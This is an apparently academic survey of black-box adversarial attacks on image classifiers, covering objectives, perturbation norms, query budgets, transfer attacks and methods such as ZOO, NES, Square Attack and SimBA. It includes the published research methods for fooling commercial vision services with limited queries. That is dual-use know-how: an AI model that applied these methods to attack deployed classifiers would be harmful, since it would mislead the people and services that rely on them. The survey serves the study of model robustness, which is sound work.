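# Black-box adversarial attacks on image classifiers with gradient-free and tensor-train optimisation

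## The attack as an optimisation problem

An adversarial attack on an image classifier changes a picture slightly so that the classifier gives it a wrong class. In a black-box attack, the attacker cannot look inside the classifier and can only submit pictures and see the answers. The attacker therefore has to search the possible small changes to the pixels for one that changes the answer, using a limited number of submissions. Researchers have tried many gradient-free optimisers on this search. These methods use a function's values but not its slopes, and some of them rely on the tensor train, a compact format for very large arrays of numbers. *Tensor Train Decomposition for Adversarial Attacks on Computer Vision Models* (Chertkov and Oseledets, 2023) combines one of these tensor-train optimisers with a map of the important pixels in the picture, in an attack called TETRADAT.

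### Classifiers and adversarial perturbations

A computer stores a colour image as a list of numbers, three for each pixel (red, green and blue), usually scaled to lie between 0 and 1. A neural-network classifier takes that list and returns one score for each class. The last step of the network, the softmax function, turns its raw outputs (the logits) into non-negative scores that sum to 1, so people read them as probabilities. Here s(k, x) denotes the score of class k on image x, and the predicted class is the k with the highest score.

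Papers on these attacks often use two sets of labelled images, ImageNet and CIFAR-10. ImageNet has photographs in 1,000 classes. Most networks take them at 224 × 224 pixels, which gives 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 values per image. Some networks use larger inputs, such as Inception v3, which takes 299 × 299 pixels, or 268,203 values. CIFAR-10 has 10 classes, and its images are 32 × 32 pixels, or 3,072 values.

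An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an input image that makes a classifier mislabel it. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) gives the best-known example. GoogLeNet, an ImageNet classifier, labelled a photograph "panda" with 57.7% confidence. Moving every pixel value up or down by 0.007 changed the label to "gibbon", with 99.3% confidence. On GoogLeNet's input scale, 0.007 is the smallest step an 8-bit image file can record, and a person sees no difference between the two pictures.

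Goodfellow and colleagues use a linear model to explain why tiny changes to an input can have a large effect on a classifier's output. Suppose a score is a weighted sum of n input values and the average weight has size m. If every value changes by ε in the direction that raises the score, the score rises by ε × m × n. With ε = 0.007 and n = 150,528, the rise is about 1,054 times the average weight. Random noise of the same size has almost no effect by comparison, because its contributions cancel on average. The hard part is therefore finding which values to raise and which to lower. Goodfellow and colleagues use the gradient, which gives the rate at which the model's error changes with each input value, but a black-box attacker has no access to it.

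The idea of manipulating inputs to cause misclassification is older than deep learning. *Adversarial examples in the physical world* (2016) credits Dalvi and colleagues with work on it in 2004, and cites Biggio and colleagues in 2013 on small modifications at test time. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) applied the idea to deep networks. It searched for the smallest change to a picture that produces a chosen wrong label, and made AlexNet, an early ImageNet network, label a set of unrelated pictures as ostriches. *SoK* (Suya, Suri and colleagues, 2023), a survey of black-box attacks, counted 164.

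### What the search minimises

Let c be the class that the classifier gives to the original image x, and z the perturbation. The untargeted attack, which accepts any wrong class, is the problem

> minimise s(c, x + z) over all z with ‖z‖ ≤ ε, where x + z must still be a valid image.

The bars denote a norm, which measures the size of the change, and ε is the largest size allowed. Chertkov and Oseledets use this form. The attacker doesn't need the true minimum, which would be infeasible to certify for a neural network. The search can stop once it finds an allowed z for which some other class has the highest score.

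A common alternative is the margin loss, which is the score of the true class minus the highest score among the other classes. *Square Attack* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2019), one of the standard black-box attacks, minimises this loss. The attack has a natural stopping point because the margin drops below zero exactly when another class scores higher than the true one.

With two classes the objectives rank every candidate the same way, because the margin is then just 2s − 1. With more classes they can disagree. A true-class score above 0.5 means the classifier is still right, and a score below one divided by the number of classes means it is wrong, but anything in between could go either way. Take two candidate perturbations on ImageNet:

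- One lowers the true-class score to 0.40 and scatters the rest over hundreds of classes, none above 0.05. Its margin is 0.35.
- The other leaves the true class at 0.48 but lifts a single rival to 0.47. Its margin is 0.01.

A search on the score selects the 0.40 candidate, while a search on the margin selects the 0.48 candidate, which is very close to a successful attack.

Whether the margin uses probabilities or logits also matters, at least for attackers with gradients. In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) compared seven objectives for targeted gradient-based attacks on handwritten-digit classifiers. With random target classes, the margin on probabilities succeeded on 44% to 74% of images, depending on how they kept pixel values in range, while the same margin on logits succeeded on all of them. Probabilities do worse partly because the softmax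 is nearly flat wherever the model is confident. For one probability-based objective, they measured an average slope of 2⁻²⁰ around the original image, compared with 2⁻¹ at the nearest adversarial one.

Their finding probably carries over only in part to gradient-free attacks. A gradient-free method that only ranks candidates can work on a flat objective as long as the scores preserve the right order. Flatness becomes a problem when the service rounds its scores and returns both 0.99998 and 0.99997 as 1.00. An attacker who receives unrounded probabilities can also undo the softmax, because the difference between the logarithms of two scores equals the difference between their logits.

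### Measuring the size of a change

Four norms are in use. Suppose an image had only four values and the perturbation were z = (0.03, 0, −0.04, 0).

| Norm | What it measures | Value for z |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | number of changed values | 2 |
| L1 | sum of the absolute changes | 0.03 + 0.04 = 0.07 |
| L2 | Euclidean length of the change | √(0.0009 + 0.0016) = 0.05 |
| L∞ | largest single change | 0.04 |

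On a real image, which of two changes counts as larger can depend on the norm. Changing every value of a 224 × 224 ImageNet image by 4/255 gives an L∞ norm of about 0.016, an L0 norm of 150,528, an L1 norm of about 2,361 and an L2 norm of about 6.1. Changing a single value from 0 to 1 gives a norm of 1 in all four cases. The single-value change is therefore over sixty times larger by L∞, but more than two thousand times smaller by L1. Comparing attacks by one norm thus favours attacks designed for that norm.

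The L0 distance depends on what is counted. Carlini and Wagner count pixels, so recolouring one pixel counts as 1 however many of its three colour values change. They point out that an earlier attack counted each colour value separately, so the same edit could count as up to 3.

All of these norms approximate what a person would notice, and Carlini and Wagner say that none is a perfect measure of it. Some researchers fix the bound ε in advance and test only whether an attack succeeds within it. Others, starting with Szegedy and colleagues, look for the smallest perturbation that works, which takes significantly more queries according to Andriushchenko and colleagues.

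### What the attacker may see

The classifier under attack is called the target model. An attacker with white-box access knows the model's weights and can compute gradients directly. With black-box access, the attacker can only send the model images and observe its output. Suya and colleagues distinguish three types of output: scores for all classes, scores for the top few classes, and only the top label, without a score.

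A score-based attack uses the classifier's scores. A label-only attack, which some papers call "decision-based", gets much less information, because a candidate that nearly succeeds returns the same label as one that had no effect. Label-only attacks therefore usually start from an image that already gets the wrong label and reduce its distance from the original.

Most score-based research assumes that the attacker sees the full list of scores, which is more than some commercial services return. Suya and colleagues note that Google's Cloud Vision has tens of thousands of labels and is unlikely to return scores for all of them, and that Clarifai's models return at most 200. They found only one published attack designed for partial lists. The restriction matters less for untargeted attacks, because the original class stays on top until the attack succeeds, so its score is available even if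 the service returns only one class. An attack that uses the margin also needs the runner-up's score.

A targeted attack is harder because the attacker wants one particular wrong class t and tries to raise s(t, x + z) above all other scores. On ImageNet, any of the 999 wrong classes counts as success for an untargeted attack, but only t counts for a targeted one. When Suya and colleagues ran targeted attacks with only the top score visible, their adapted method beat the previous best for that setting but did worse than an attack that used no scores. TETRADAT is untargeted, so its success rates should be compared with those of other untargeted attacks.

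### The query budget

A query is one image submitted to the target model, and the query budget is the maximum number of queries the attacker may spend on one attack. Queries are the main constraint when someone else controls access to the model. Suya and colleagues give three reasons to limit them: the service may restrict the rate of requests, it may charge for each one, and the attacker may want to avoid attracting attention. If the model instead runs in an encrypted enclave on the attacker's own hardware, the attacker can query it as often as they like.

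Andriushchenko and colleagues designed their default schedule around 10,000 queries, and Chertkov and Oseledets limited their attack to the same number. For a 224 × 224 ImageNet image, that is one query for every 15 input values, which is too few to estimate the gradient one value at a time.

The success rate of an attack is the share of attacked images that end up misclassified within the query budget, where all the images were correctly classified at the start. The rate means little without the budget and the norm bound. Average query counts can also mislead. Andriushchenko and colleagues, for instance, plot averages over successful attacks only, so a method that fails on every difficult image can appear to need few queries.

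Counting queries also ignores the attacker's own computing time. Suya and colleagues criticise a similar omission in evaluations of attacks that run on a local model, which tend to compare methods at an equal number of iterations. When the methods were given equal time instead, some of the faster ones ran more iterations and reached notably higher success rates. The same concern applies to any optimiser that does heavy calculation between queries.

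### Transfer between models

The oldest way to attack a model without its gradients is to use those of a surrogate model, a second classifier that the attacker can fully inspect. The attacker computes a perturbation on the surrogate and sends the perturbed image to the target model, which often misclassifies it too.

Szegedy and colleagues reported this in the same paper that introduced the problem for deep networks. They trained several classifiers on MNIST, a set of handwritten digit images with 784 grey values each, then made adversarial images for each classifier and tested them on the others. Two of the classifiers were small neural networks that differed in the width of their hidden layers, and both classified their training images perfectly. Images made for the wider network fooled the narrower one 20.3% of the time, while those made for the narrower network fooled the wider one 6.6%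 of the time. Larger random noise never fooled either network.

Not every error rate in that experiment is evidence of transfer. One heavily constrained linear classifier misclassified 21.1% of the images made for the narrower network, but it also misclassified 21.2% of the unaltered training images.

Goodfellow and colleagues explain transfer by arguing that models trained for the same task learn similar weights, so a direction that causes errors in one should cause errors in the other. They also expected the models to make the same mistake, and tested this on MNIST with a deep network and a simple linear classifier. On adversarial images that both got wrong, the linear classifier gave the same wrong answer as the deep network 84.6% of the time. A third, much less linear model agreed only 54.3% of the time, so the explanation accounts for much of the effect but not all of it.

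An attacker with no suitable surrogate can train one. *A Review of Adversarial Attacks in Computer Vision* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2023) describes a method by Nicolas Papernot and colleagues. The attacker collects a few images, has the target model label them, trains a surrogate on those labels, generates new images that help to trace the target's decision boundary, and repeats the process. Perturbations made on the finished surrogate fooled a network hosted by the company MetaMind 84.24% of the time, and classifiers hosted by Amazon and Google 96.19% and 88.94% of the time. The method still needs queries to the target, but uses them to train the surrogate.

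How well transfer works depends on how closely the surrogate resembles the target. Suya and colleagues found that in the most studied setting the surrogate's training data matches the target's, which makes a close resemblance easy to achieve, and they cite evidence that success can fall substantially without that overlap. A pure transfer attack also can't be corrected when it fails, because it uses no feedback from the target.

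Hybrid attacks query the target model and use a surrogate to provide a better starting point or a smaller search space. Chertkov and Oseledets doubt that a single surrogate can reveal much about another model's weaknesses, so their TETRADAT attack uses the surrogate only to choose which pixels to change. It then uses the target model's scores to search for the changes to those pixels.

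## Why classical gradient-free methods need so many queries

Most score-based attacks reduce each query to one number, the loss on one image. The classical gradient-free methods differ in which images they submit and how they use these losses to choose the next ones. Below, d is the number of values the search may change, which is 150,528 for a whole 224 × 224 image.

### One pixel value at a time

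The most direct approach is to measure the gradient. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *ZOO*, take a single pixel value, submit the image once with that value raised by a small amount h and once with it lowered by h, and estimate the slope as

> gᵢ ≈ (f(x + h·eᵢ) − f(x − h·eᵢ)) / 2h

Here f is the loss, eᵢ is the pattern with a 1 in position i and 0 everywhere else, and h is set to 0.0001.

At two queries per input value, estimating one gradient takes 301,056 queries when d = 150,528, about thirty times a budget of 10,000. For the larger inputs of Inception v3, it takes 536,406. Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018), in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*, report a price of at least $2.40 per 1,000 queries for one commercial classifier, so a single gradient at d = 150,528 would have cost over $700. An attack that follows the gradient may need hundreds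 of gradient estimates.

Chen and colleagues therefore never compute the full gradient. Their attack picks 128 values at random, measures the slope for each using 256 queries in total, changes those values and picks another 128. The size of each change comes from Adam, an update rule that keeps running averages of past slopes. On ImageNet they searched a coarser grid of 3,072 values. Within 1,500 rounds, or 384,000 queries, the untargeted attack succeeded on 88.9% of 150 images. It failed on a photograph of a bagel, and they needed 15,227 rounds, or about 3.9 million queries, to get that photograph classified as a "grand piano".

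### Random directions

An attacker can also change all the pixels at once. Two queries, one on either side of the current image along a random direction u, give the slope along u. Multiplying u by that slope gives a crude estimate of the gradient, and averaging over several directions improves it.

Ilyas and colleagues do this with natural evolution strategies (NES). The method has a search distribution, which is a probability distribution over candidates that an optimiser samples from and updates. In their attack it is a cloud of Gaussian noise around the current image, with standard deviation σ = 0.001. NES improves the average loss F over the cloud instead of the loss at one point, and loss values alone are enough to estimate the gradient of that average:

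> g ≈ (1/σn) · Σ δᵢ F(x + σδᵢ)

Each of the n patterns δᵢ is independent Gaussian noise. The attack draws them in opposite pairs, δ and −δ, so each pair measures the slope along one random direction. It then moves every pixel value by a fixed step according to the sign of its estimated slope and clips the result to the allowed range. With n = 50 and an L∞ bound of 0.05, targeted attacks on Inception v3 succeeded on 99.2% of 1,000 images, with a median of 11,550 queries.

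SPSA (simultaneous perturbation stochastic approximation), which James Spall published in 1992, works in nearly the same way but draws directions whose entries are all +1 or −1. *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (2018) uses SPSA to attack defended classifiers and calls the choice of gradient-free optimiser "relatively unimportant". This is reasonable for a paper that aims to reveal weaknesses other attacks missed, because any successful attack does so regardless of how many queries it uses, but the choice matters when an attacker has a limited query budget.

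Random directions are inefficient because almost all of them are nearly perpendicular to the gradient. For d perpendicular axes in a random orientation, the squared cosines between the gradient and the axes add up to 1. No axis is favoured, so each squared cosine averages 1/d. At d = 150,528, a typical cosine is about 1/388.

Averaging over m directions raises the squared cosine between the estimate and the true gradient to about m/d, as long as m is much smaller than d. The NES attack uses 25 directions per step on 268,203 values, so the cosine is about 0.01, an angle of more than 89 degrees. The attack still works because the useful part of the estimate adds up over many steps (231 in the median attack), while the errors mostly cancel.

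### Populations of candidates

Evolutionary methods keep a population of candidate perturbations, evaluate each one with a query, and build new candidates from the better ones, without estimating a gradient.

**Differential evolution** makes a new candidate by taking one member of the population and adding a multiple of the difference between two others. The new candidate replaces its parent if it scores better. *One pixel attack for fooling deep neural networks* (Su, Vargas and Sakurai, 2017) uses this method to find a single pixel whose recolouring changes the label. Each candidate has only five numbers, two for the pixel's position and three for its colour. With 400 candidates per generation and up to 100 generations, an attack can take about 40,000 queries.

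Su and colleagues leave out crossover (the mixing of individual values from two candidates), so every new candidate is a combination of old ones. Apart from clipping, a population of N members therefore stays in the flat space of at most N − 1 dimensions that passes through its starting points. This doesn't matter with 400 members when each candidate has only five numbers, but in full pixel space 400 members would cover at most 399 of 150,528 dimensions.

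**Genetic algorithms** rely on crossover and mutation. *GenAttack* (Alzantot, Sharma and colleagues, 2018) starts from random noise within the L∞ bound. Candidates with a higher score for the target class are more likely to become parents. A child takes each pixel value from one or the other of its two parents (crossover), then receives some random changes (mutation), and the best candidate always survives. Alzantot and colleagues point out that high-dimensional searches call for large populations, but that every member needs a query in every generation. They settled for fewer than ten members, and for six on the smaller images.

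**Particle swarms** give each candidate a velocity. At each step, the method pulls the candidate towards the best position it has visited and the best that any candidate has found. Mosli, Wright and colleagues (2019) built two attacks this way in *They Might NOT Be Giants*. Zarzecki and Arabas (2026), in *Large-scale Testing Global Optimization Methods with Black-box Adversarial Attacks*, cite a success rate of 99.6% for the approach on CIFAR-10, with fewer queries than ZOO.

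**CMA-ES** (covariance matrix adaptation evolution strategy) samples from a Gaussian distribution, as NES does, but also learns its shape. After each generation, it moves the centre towards the best samples and updates a covariance matrix, which records how much each value should vary and which values should vary together. This helps a great deal on problems with a few dozen variables, because new samples tend to follow directions that have worked.

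The CMA-ES covariance matrix is too large to use on a full image. It has d(d + 1)/2 distinct entries, which is about 11.3 billion at d = 150,528, or 45 gigabytes at four bytes each. Drawing samples from it normally requires a decomposition that takes on the order of d³ operations, about 3.4 × 10¹⁵. Even an attacker with enough memory and time would have too few queries to estimate the matrix well, because the usual default population at this size is 39 and 10,000 queries allow only 256 generations. Simplified versions keep only the d variances and lose the information about which pixels should change together. CMA-ES is practical when a candidate is small. Zarzecki and Arabas mention a 2024 comparison by Clare and colleagues that included it in one-pixel attacks, where a candidate has five numbers and the matrix has only 15 distinct entries.

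### How the cost grows with dimension

For methods that use random directions, the number of queries in theory grows in proportion to the input dimension d. If the loss is smooth, meaning that its gradient changes by at most L per unit of distance, a well-chosen step along the exact gradient g lowers the loss by at least ‖g‖²/2L. For a random direction, the guaranteed decrease is this amount times the squared cosine of the angle between that direction and g, which averages 1/d. The random method therefore needs about d steps to match one gradient step.

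In *Random Gradient-Free Minimization of Convex Functions* (2017), Nesterov and Spokoiny proved that their random methods need at most on the order of d times as many steps as the corresponding gradient methods, where d is the number of variables. This bound holds for smooth convex functions, which have no local minima other than the global one. Duchi, Jordan and colleagues, in *Optimal Rates for Zero-Order Convex Optimization* (2015), studied convex problems with random noise in which the method can evaluate the function at two points under the same noise. After the same number of steps, the error bound is √d times larger than for gradient methods. Since the error falls with the square root of the number of steps, the method needs d times as many steps to reach the same bound. They also proved that no other method using such evaluations can do much better in the worst case.

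Gradient-free methods need even more queries when every function value carries fresh noise. Jamieson, Nowak and Recht showed in *Query Complexity of Derivative-Free Optimization* (2012) that after T queries in d dimensions, the worst-case error cannot shrink faster than √(d/T), even for strongly convex functions, which curve upwards everywhere. Methods that use noisy gradients reach an error of about 1/T on the same functions.

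An attack on a classifier meets few of these assumptions. A neural network's loss isn't convex, and for smooth non-convex functions the theory guarantees only a point where the gradient is close to zero. But most classifiers return the same scores for the same image, so the bounds for noisy evaluations overestimate the number of queries needed. The bounds also give the number of steps needed to get close to the minimum, whereas an attack can stop as soon as the label changes.

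Ilyas and colleagues give a bound in which the number of samples does not depend on d, but it concerns the length of the estimated gradient. An estimate can have the right length and still point in a nearly useless direction.

### Whether dimension alone is the obstacle

The linear model that Goodfellow and colleagues used also shows how the number of pixels affects an attack. If g is the gradient and ε is the L∞ bound, the best perturbation gains ε‖g‖₁, where ‖g‖₁ is the gradient's L1 norm. A random pattern of +ε and −ε typically has a positive or negative effect of only about ε‖g‖₂, where ‖g‖₂ is the L2 norm.

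If all slopes have the same size, ‖g‖₁ is √d times ‖g‖₂, so the best pattern on a 224 × 224 image shifts the score 388 times as much as a random one. In the example built on the panda image, the best change of 0.007 per value shifted the score by 1,054 times the average weight. A random pattern of the same size would shift it by about 2.7 times the average weight.

What extra pixels do depends on the slopes they bring:

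- Suppose each pixel splits into four, each with a quarter of the old slope. Then ‖g‖₁ stays the same and ‖g‖₂ halves. A successful perturbation exists at the same ε as before, but random patterns have half the effect.
- Suppose the new pixels have slopes as large as the old ones. Then ‖g‖₁ grows with d, so a smaller ε is enough for a successful attack. At that smaller ε, however, the effect of a random pattern shrinks in proportion to 1/√d.
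- Suppose the new pixels have no effect on the score. Then both norms stay the same.

In the first two cases a successful perturbation is at least as easy to have as before, but harder to find by chance.

The same model shows how much an attacker gains from a given number of queries. Suppose the attacker measures the slope along m random directions, averages the results as NES does, and moves every pixel by ε according to the estimated sign. The estimate for each pixel is its true slope plus noise of size ‖g‖₂/√m. When m is much smaller than d, most signs are right only slightly more than half the time, and the total gain is about 0.8 × ε × √m × ‖g‖₂. This formula doesn't contain d, so adding pixels that have no effect on the score, for instance, would not raise the number of queries needed.

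With m = 5,000 directions (10,000 queries), d = 150,528 and slopes of equal size, the gain is about 14% of the best possible. If the attacker instead used those queries to measure 5,000 single pixel values exactly, as ZOO does, and changed only those pixels, the gain would be 3.3%. Both attackers measure the same share of the gradient, but the first can change every pixel by the full allowed amount. This explains part of NES's advantage over ZOO. Under an L2 bound, both reach the same share of the best gain, √(m/d), and the number of queries needed for a given share grows in proportion to d, as in the theory.

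Real networks aren't linear, but measured query counts agree that dimension explains only part of the cost.

| Attack | Dataset | Values searched | Goal | Queries per success | Measured by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One Pixel | CIFAR-10 | 5 | targeted | 12,400 to 20,000 (mean) | Su and colleagues |
| ZOO | CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | targeted | 2,064,798 (median) | Alzantot and colleagues |
| GenAttack | CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | targeted | 804 (median) | Alzantot and colleagues |
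| GenAttack, basic version | ImageNet | 268,203 | targeted | 97,493 (median) | Alzantot and colleagues |
| NES | ImageNet | 268,203 | targeted | 11,550 (median) | Ilyas and colleagues |

The one-pixel attack searches over only five numbers, yet it needs more queries than NES, which searches over 268,203. Few single-pixel changes alter the label, and the score can jump when the position shifts by one pixel, so finding a good candidate gives little help in finding a better one. ZOO took two million queries on images with only 3,072 values, enough to measure the full gradient 336 times. It needs some of those queries because it also tries to make the perturbation as small as possible.

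The difference between the two GenAttack rows does look like an effect of dimension. ImageNet inputs have 87 times as many values as CIFAR-10 inputs, and the basic version of GenAttack needed 121 times as many queries on ImageNet. The comparison doesn't isolate dimension, because the ImageNet network is also different and has 1,000 classes instead of 10. The full version of GenAttack, which searches a smaller space and adjusts its mutation settings during the search, reduced the median on ImageNet to 11,081 queries.

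Measuring one gradient of a CIFAR-10 image takes 6,144 queries, but recent untargeted attacks need far fewer. *Reinforcement Learning Inspired Black-box Adversarial Attacks for Computer Vision* (Krone, Hoemann and Hallerbach, 2026) tests a method called RIBA on 9,498 images with an L∞ bound of 8/255. RIBA needed a median of 50 queries, compared with 67 for Square Attack. It samples from a Gaussian search distribution with a separate mean and spread for each value, and trains a small network to predict the loss of a perturbation. RIBA thus replaces some of the queries that older methods need with the attacker's own computation, updating the network 40 times and the search distribution 120 times between queries.

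### Seven general-purpose optimisers on the same images

The figures above come from attacks on different models with different goals. Zarzecki and Arabas, by contrast, ran seven optimisers under the same conditions: a genetic algorithm, differential evolution, three self-tuning variants of differential evolution (JADE, SADE and SHADE), the Grey Wolf Optimizer, which moves candidates towards the three best, and INFO, which uses weighted averages of candidates. Each optimiser used a software library's default settings, could change every pixel, and had a population of 500 and at most 500 generations, or 250,000 queries.

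The objective increases as the score for the true class falls, and it subtracts a penalty of α times the squared L2 norm of the perturbation. This table gives the lowest and highest success rates among the seven methods, without the penalty and with a small one.

| L∞ bound ε | CIFAR-10, α = 0 | CIFAR-10, α = 0.1 | ImageNet, α = 0 | ImageNet, α = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0–2.6% | 0–3.9% | 0% | 0% |
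| 0.1 | 1.3–28.6% | 26.0–61.0% | 10–60% | 50–90% |
| 0.2 | 10.4–59.7% | 53.2–97.4% | 15–100% | 85–100% |

The perturbation bound ε matters more than the choice of method. At ε = 0.01 nearly every attack fails, although a gradient-based attack fooled GoogLeNet at 0.007. The optimisers do well only at loose bounds such as 0.1, which is about 25 of the 255 brightness steps in an image file and three times the bound that Krone and colleagues used on CIFAR-10.

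Zarzecki and Arabas also report "First Succ.", which they define as the number of queries before the first successful perturbation, but the values fit a count of generations better. Most of the averages are below 30, and the largest is 54. If these were queries, practically all successes would fall within the first 500 candidates, which are random and do not depend on α, so changing α would have little effect on the success rate. But differential evolution's success rate on CIFAR-10 at ε = 0.1 rises from 28.6% to 59.7% when α goes from 0 to 0.1.

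If the figure counts generations, practically all the successes without the penalty came in the first generation, from random noise or from noise that the optimiser had combined once. The average there is 1.0 in every case with any successes except one, where it is 1.1. The perturbation sizes support this reading. Uniform noise between −0.1 and 0.1 has a root-mean-square size of 0.058, and successful perturbations on CIFAR-10 averaged 0.057 for the genetic algorithm and 0.056 for INFO. Those of differential evolution averaged 0.071, so that method had probably already made one round of changes.

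Oddly, seven optimisers make no progress until they also have to keep the perturbation small. Zarzecki and Arabas suggest that a moderate penalty pulls the population towards small perturbations that still cross the decision boundary. A stopping rule or a fault in the runs without the penalty could also produce this pattern. Whatever the cause, the α = 0 columns mostly measure how often strong random noise fools these two networks, so they are weak evidence about the optimisers.

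Zarzecki and Arabas conclude that the attack is easier on ImageNet than on CIFAR-10 at the same settings, and attribute this to ImageNet's larger number of pixels and classes. This agrees with the linear model at ε = 0.1 and 0.2, but at 0.01 a few attacks succeed on CIFAR-10 and none on ImageNet. The success rates are multiples of 1/77 on CIFAR-10 and 1/20 on ImageNet, which suggests samples of only 77 and 20 images. A gap of ten percentage points on ImageNet would then be a difference of two images.

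They also tested whether the problem has many local optima, which would trap a method that only makes small improvements. Their simple local search raises randomly chosen pixel values one at a time, keeping each change that doesn't worsen the objective, until the label changes. It then shrinks each changed value as far as it can. They ran it with up to 1,000 random seeds per image and took the different perturbations it found as proof of many local optima. There probably are many, since the loss of a neural network isn't convex, but this test can't show it. After the label changes, the search adjusts only the pixels it has already changed, so its result depends on which pixels it picked. Different seeds would give different perturbations even on a linear classifier with two classes, where the smallest successful perturbation in L2 norm is unique.

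## Restricting the perturbation to fewer parameters

Neighbouring pixels in a photograph tend to be similar, and many image classifiers process them in small patches. An attack can exploit both facts by searching only perturbations with a simple structure. For example, a perturbation that is constant on blocks of 7 × 7 pixels has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 free values on a 224 × 224 image, instead of 150,528. However, for some images there may be no successful perturbation with the chosen structure, or only a more visible one.

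### Squares and stripes

Square Attack changes one square of pixels at a time. Andriushchenko and colleagues built it on random search, which makes a random change, queries the model and keeps the change only if the loss falls. Under an L∞ bound, each step works as follows:

1. Pick a random position for a square of the current size.
2. For each of the three colours, pick +ε or −ε at random and set the perturbation to that value across the whole square.
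3. Clip the image to the valid range, query the model, and keep the new image if its margin loss is lower.

The square starts at 5% of the image, or about 50 × 50 pixels on a 224 × 224 image, and shrinks in eight stages to 3 × 3. Apart from clipping, every value of the perturbation is always +ε or −ε. This restriction doesn't weaken the attack in the linear model, because the best perturbation also uses only those two values. The attack misses some fine patterns, such as a checkerboard of single pixels, and it rejects any step that makes the perturbation worse, even if that step would lead to a better one later.

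Squares suit convolutional networks, which begin by sliding small filters over the image. A filter can respond most strongly when the change covers its whole window. A 3 × 3 filter fits in 16 positions inside a 6 × 6 square of changed pixels. A 4 × 9 rectangle has the same number of pixels but allows 14 positions, and a 2 × 18 strip allows none. Andriushchenko and colleagues proved that a square allows the most positions for a given number of pixels.

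The attack starts from vertical stripes one pixel wide, each with a random choice of +ε or −ε for every colour channel, because convolutional networks proved particularly sensitive to them. On VGG-16-BN, an ImageNet network, the median successful attack took a single query, so the stripes alone were enough in at least half of the successful attacks.

Andriushchenko and colleagues tested these choices on 1,000 ImageNet images with a ResNet-50 network and ε = 0.05. Every version had a failure rate of 0.0%, but the query counts differed widely.

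| Pixels changed at each step | Signs | Start | Mean queries | Median queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| scattered | independent | stripes | 401 | 48 |
| square | independent | stripes | 153 | 15 |
| rectangle | one per colour | stripes | 93 | 16 |
| square | one per colour | random | 91 | 26 |
| square | one per colour | stripes | 73 | 11 |

Most of the reduction in queries comes from grouping the pixels and giving the perturbation the same sign throughout each group. Starting from a striped perturbation helps mainly on easy images, where it more than halves the median number of queries.

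Square Attack does not estimate gradients, so it also works on models with misleading gradients. The standard white-box attack, projected gradient descent (PGD), repeats small gradient steps and keeps the perturbation within the bound. On an MNIST network trained to resist L∞ attacks, 100 restarts of PGD with an L2 bound of 2.5 left 36.0% of images correctly classified, while a single run of Square Attack left 2.4%.

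### A fixed list of directions

SimBA, the attack introduced in *Simple Black-box Adversarial Attacks* (Guo, Gardner and colleagues, 2019), takes its changes from a list of perpendicular directions of length 1, chosen in advance and tried in random order. It adds 0.2 times a direction to the image and keeps the result if the score of the true class falls. Otherwise it tries subtracting the same amount, and if that doesn't help either, it drops the direction. An update takes 1.4 to 1.5 queries on average. Since the directions are perpendicular and SimBA never uses one twice, the L2 norm of the perturbation after T accepted steps is 0.2 × √T, or 2 after 100 steps.

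The list can consist of single pixel values, which keeps the number of changed values low, or of cosine waves, the smooth patterns that JPEG compression uses to represent images. For the waves, SimBA starts with the lowest eighth of the frequencies and adds higher ones when these run out. In a test on ResNet-50, adding or subtracting a random low-frequency wave lowered the true-class score in 98% of cases, compared with 73% for a random pixel value.

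On 1,000 ImageNet images, untargeted attacks needed a median of 944 queries when they changed single pixel values and 582 when they added low-frequency waves. For targeted attacks, the medians were 7,038 and 4,854. The pixel version eventually succeeded on every image, but the wave version still failed on about 2.5% of the targeted attacks after 60,000 queries, probably because those images needed finer detail than low frequencies provide.

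Andriushchenko and colleagues point out that SimBA also can't undo a poor step, because it never reuses a direction. They compared its wave version with an L2 version of Square Attack, which moves part of the perturbation from one square window to another while keeping the perturbation's total length the same. With an L2 bound of 5 on Inception v3, SimBA failed on 35.5% of images and Square Attack on 7.1%. SimBA averaged 651 queries over its own successes and Square Attack 1,100 over its own, but on the images where all the compared attacks succeeded, SimBA averaged 647 and Square Attack 352.

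### Coarse grids and learned codes

Attacks that estimate gradients can also use the similarity of neighbouring pixels. NES uses no prior knowledge of the gradient. Ilyas, Engstrom and Mądry (2018), in *Prior Convictions*, proved that it is close to the best possible estimator without such knowledge, so a better attack needs some. On ImageNet, they found that neighbouring pixels have similar gradient values and that the gradient changes little between successive steps of an attack, with a typical cosine similarity of about 0.9.

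The Bandits attack keeps a running estimate of the gradient on a coarse grid. At each step it queries the classifier with a random change added to the estimate and with the same change subtracted, updates the estimate from the results, and moves the image along it. It accepts every step without a test. The estimate retains information from earlier queries, whereas NES starts each estimate from scratch. Because the grid is coarse, the attack loses any detail finer than a grid cell.

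With a budget of 10,000 queries on Inception v3, L∞ attacks with NES failed on 22.2% of images. Carrying the guess forward reduced this to 11.6%, and adding the grid reduced it to 4.6%. On the images where NES succeeded, the mean number of queries fell from 1,735 to 1,214 and then to 703. Square Attack later needed a mean of 197 queries on the same network, compared with 957 for Bandits, in tests by Andriushchenko and colleagues.

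Such a rough guess can work because an attack doesn't need an accurate gradient. Ilyas and colleagues matched the gradient's sign at a random 20% of the pixel values and chose the other signs at random. A single step of size 0.05 in that direction fooled the classifier on more than 60% of images. In the linear model, this step gives, on average, only a fifth of the best possible gain.

An attacker can also learn the family of perturbations from data. An autoencoder consists of an encoder network, which compresses an image into a short list of numbers (the code), and a decoder network, which rebuilds the image from the code. *AutoZOOM* (2018) applies ZOO's approach to such a code and uses the decoder to produce a full-size perturbation. The attacker needs suitable images to train the autoencoder, and the search can find only perturbations that the decoder can produce. A related method, NP-Attack,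 encodes the image itself. According to Krone and colleagues, it adds a random change to the code and checks whether the decoded image fools the target model. Any error in rebuilding the image then becomes part of the perturbation.

### Moving existing pixels

*Pixle* (Pomponi, Scardapane and Uncini, 2022) rearranges a small number of an image's pixels, so the attack can use only colours already in the image. Each move is defined by four whole numbers, the coordinates of the source and destination pixels. Pixle proposes moves at random and keeps those that lower the classifier's score for the true class.

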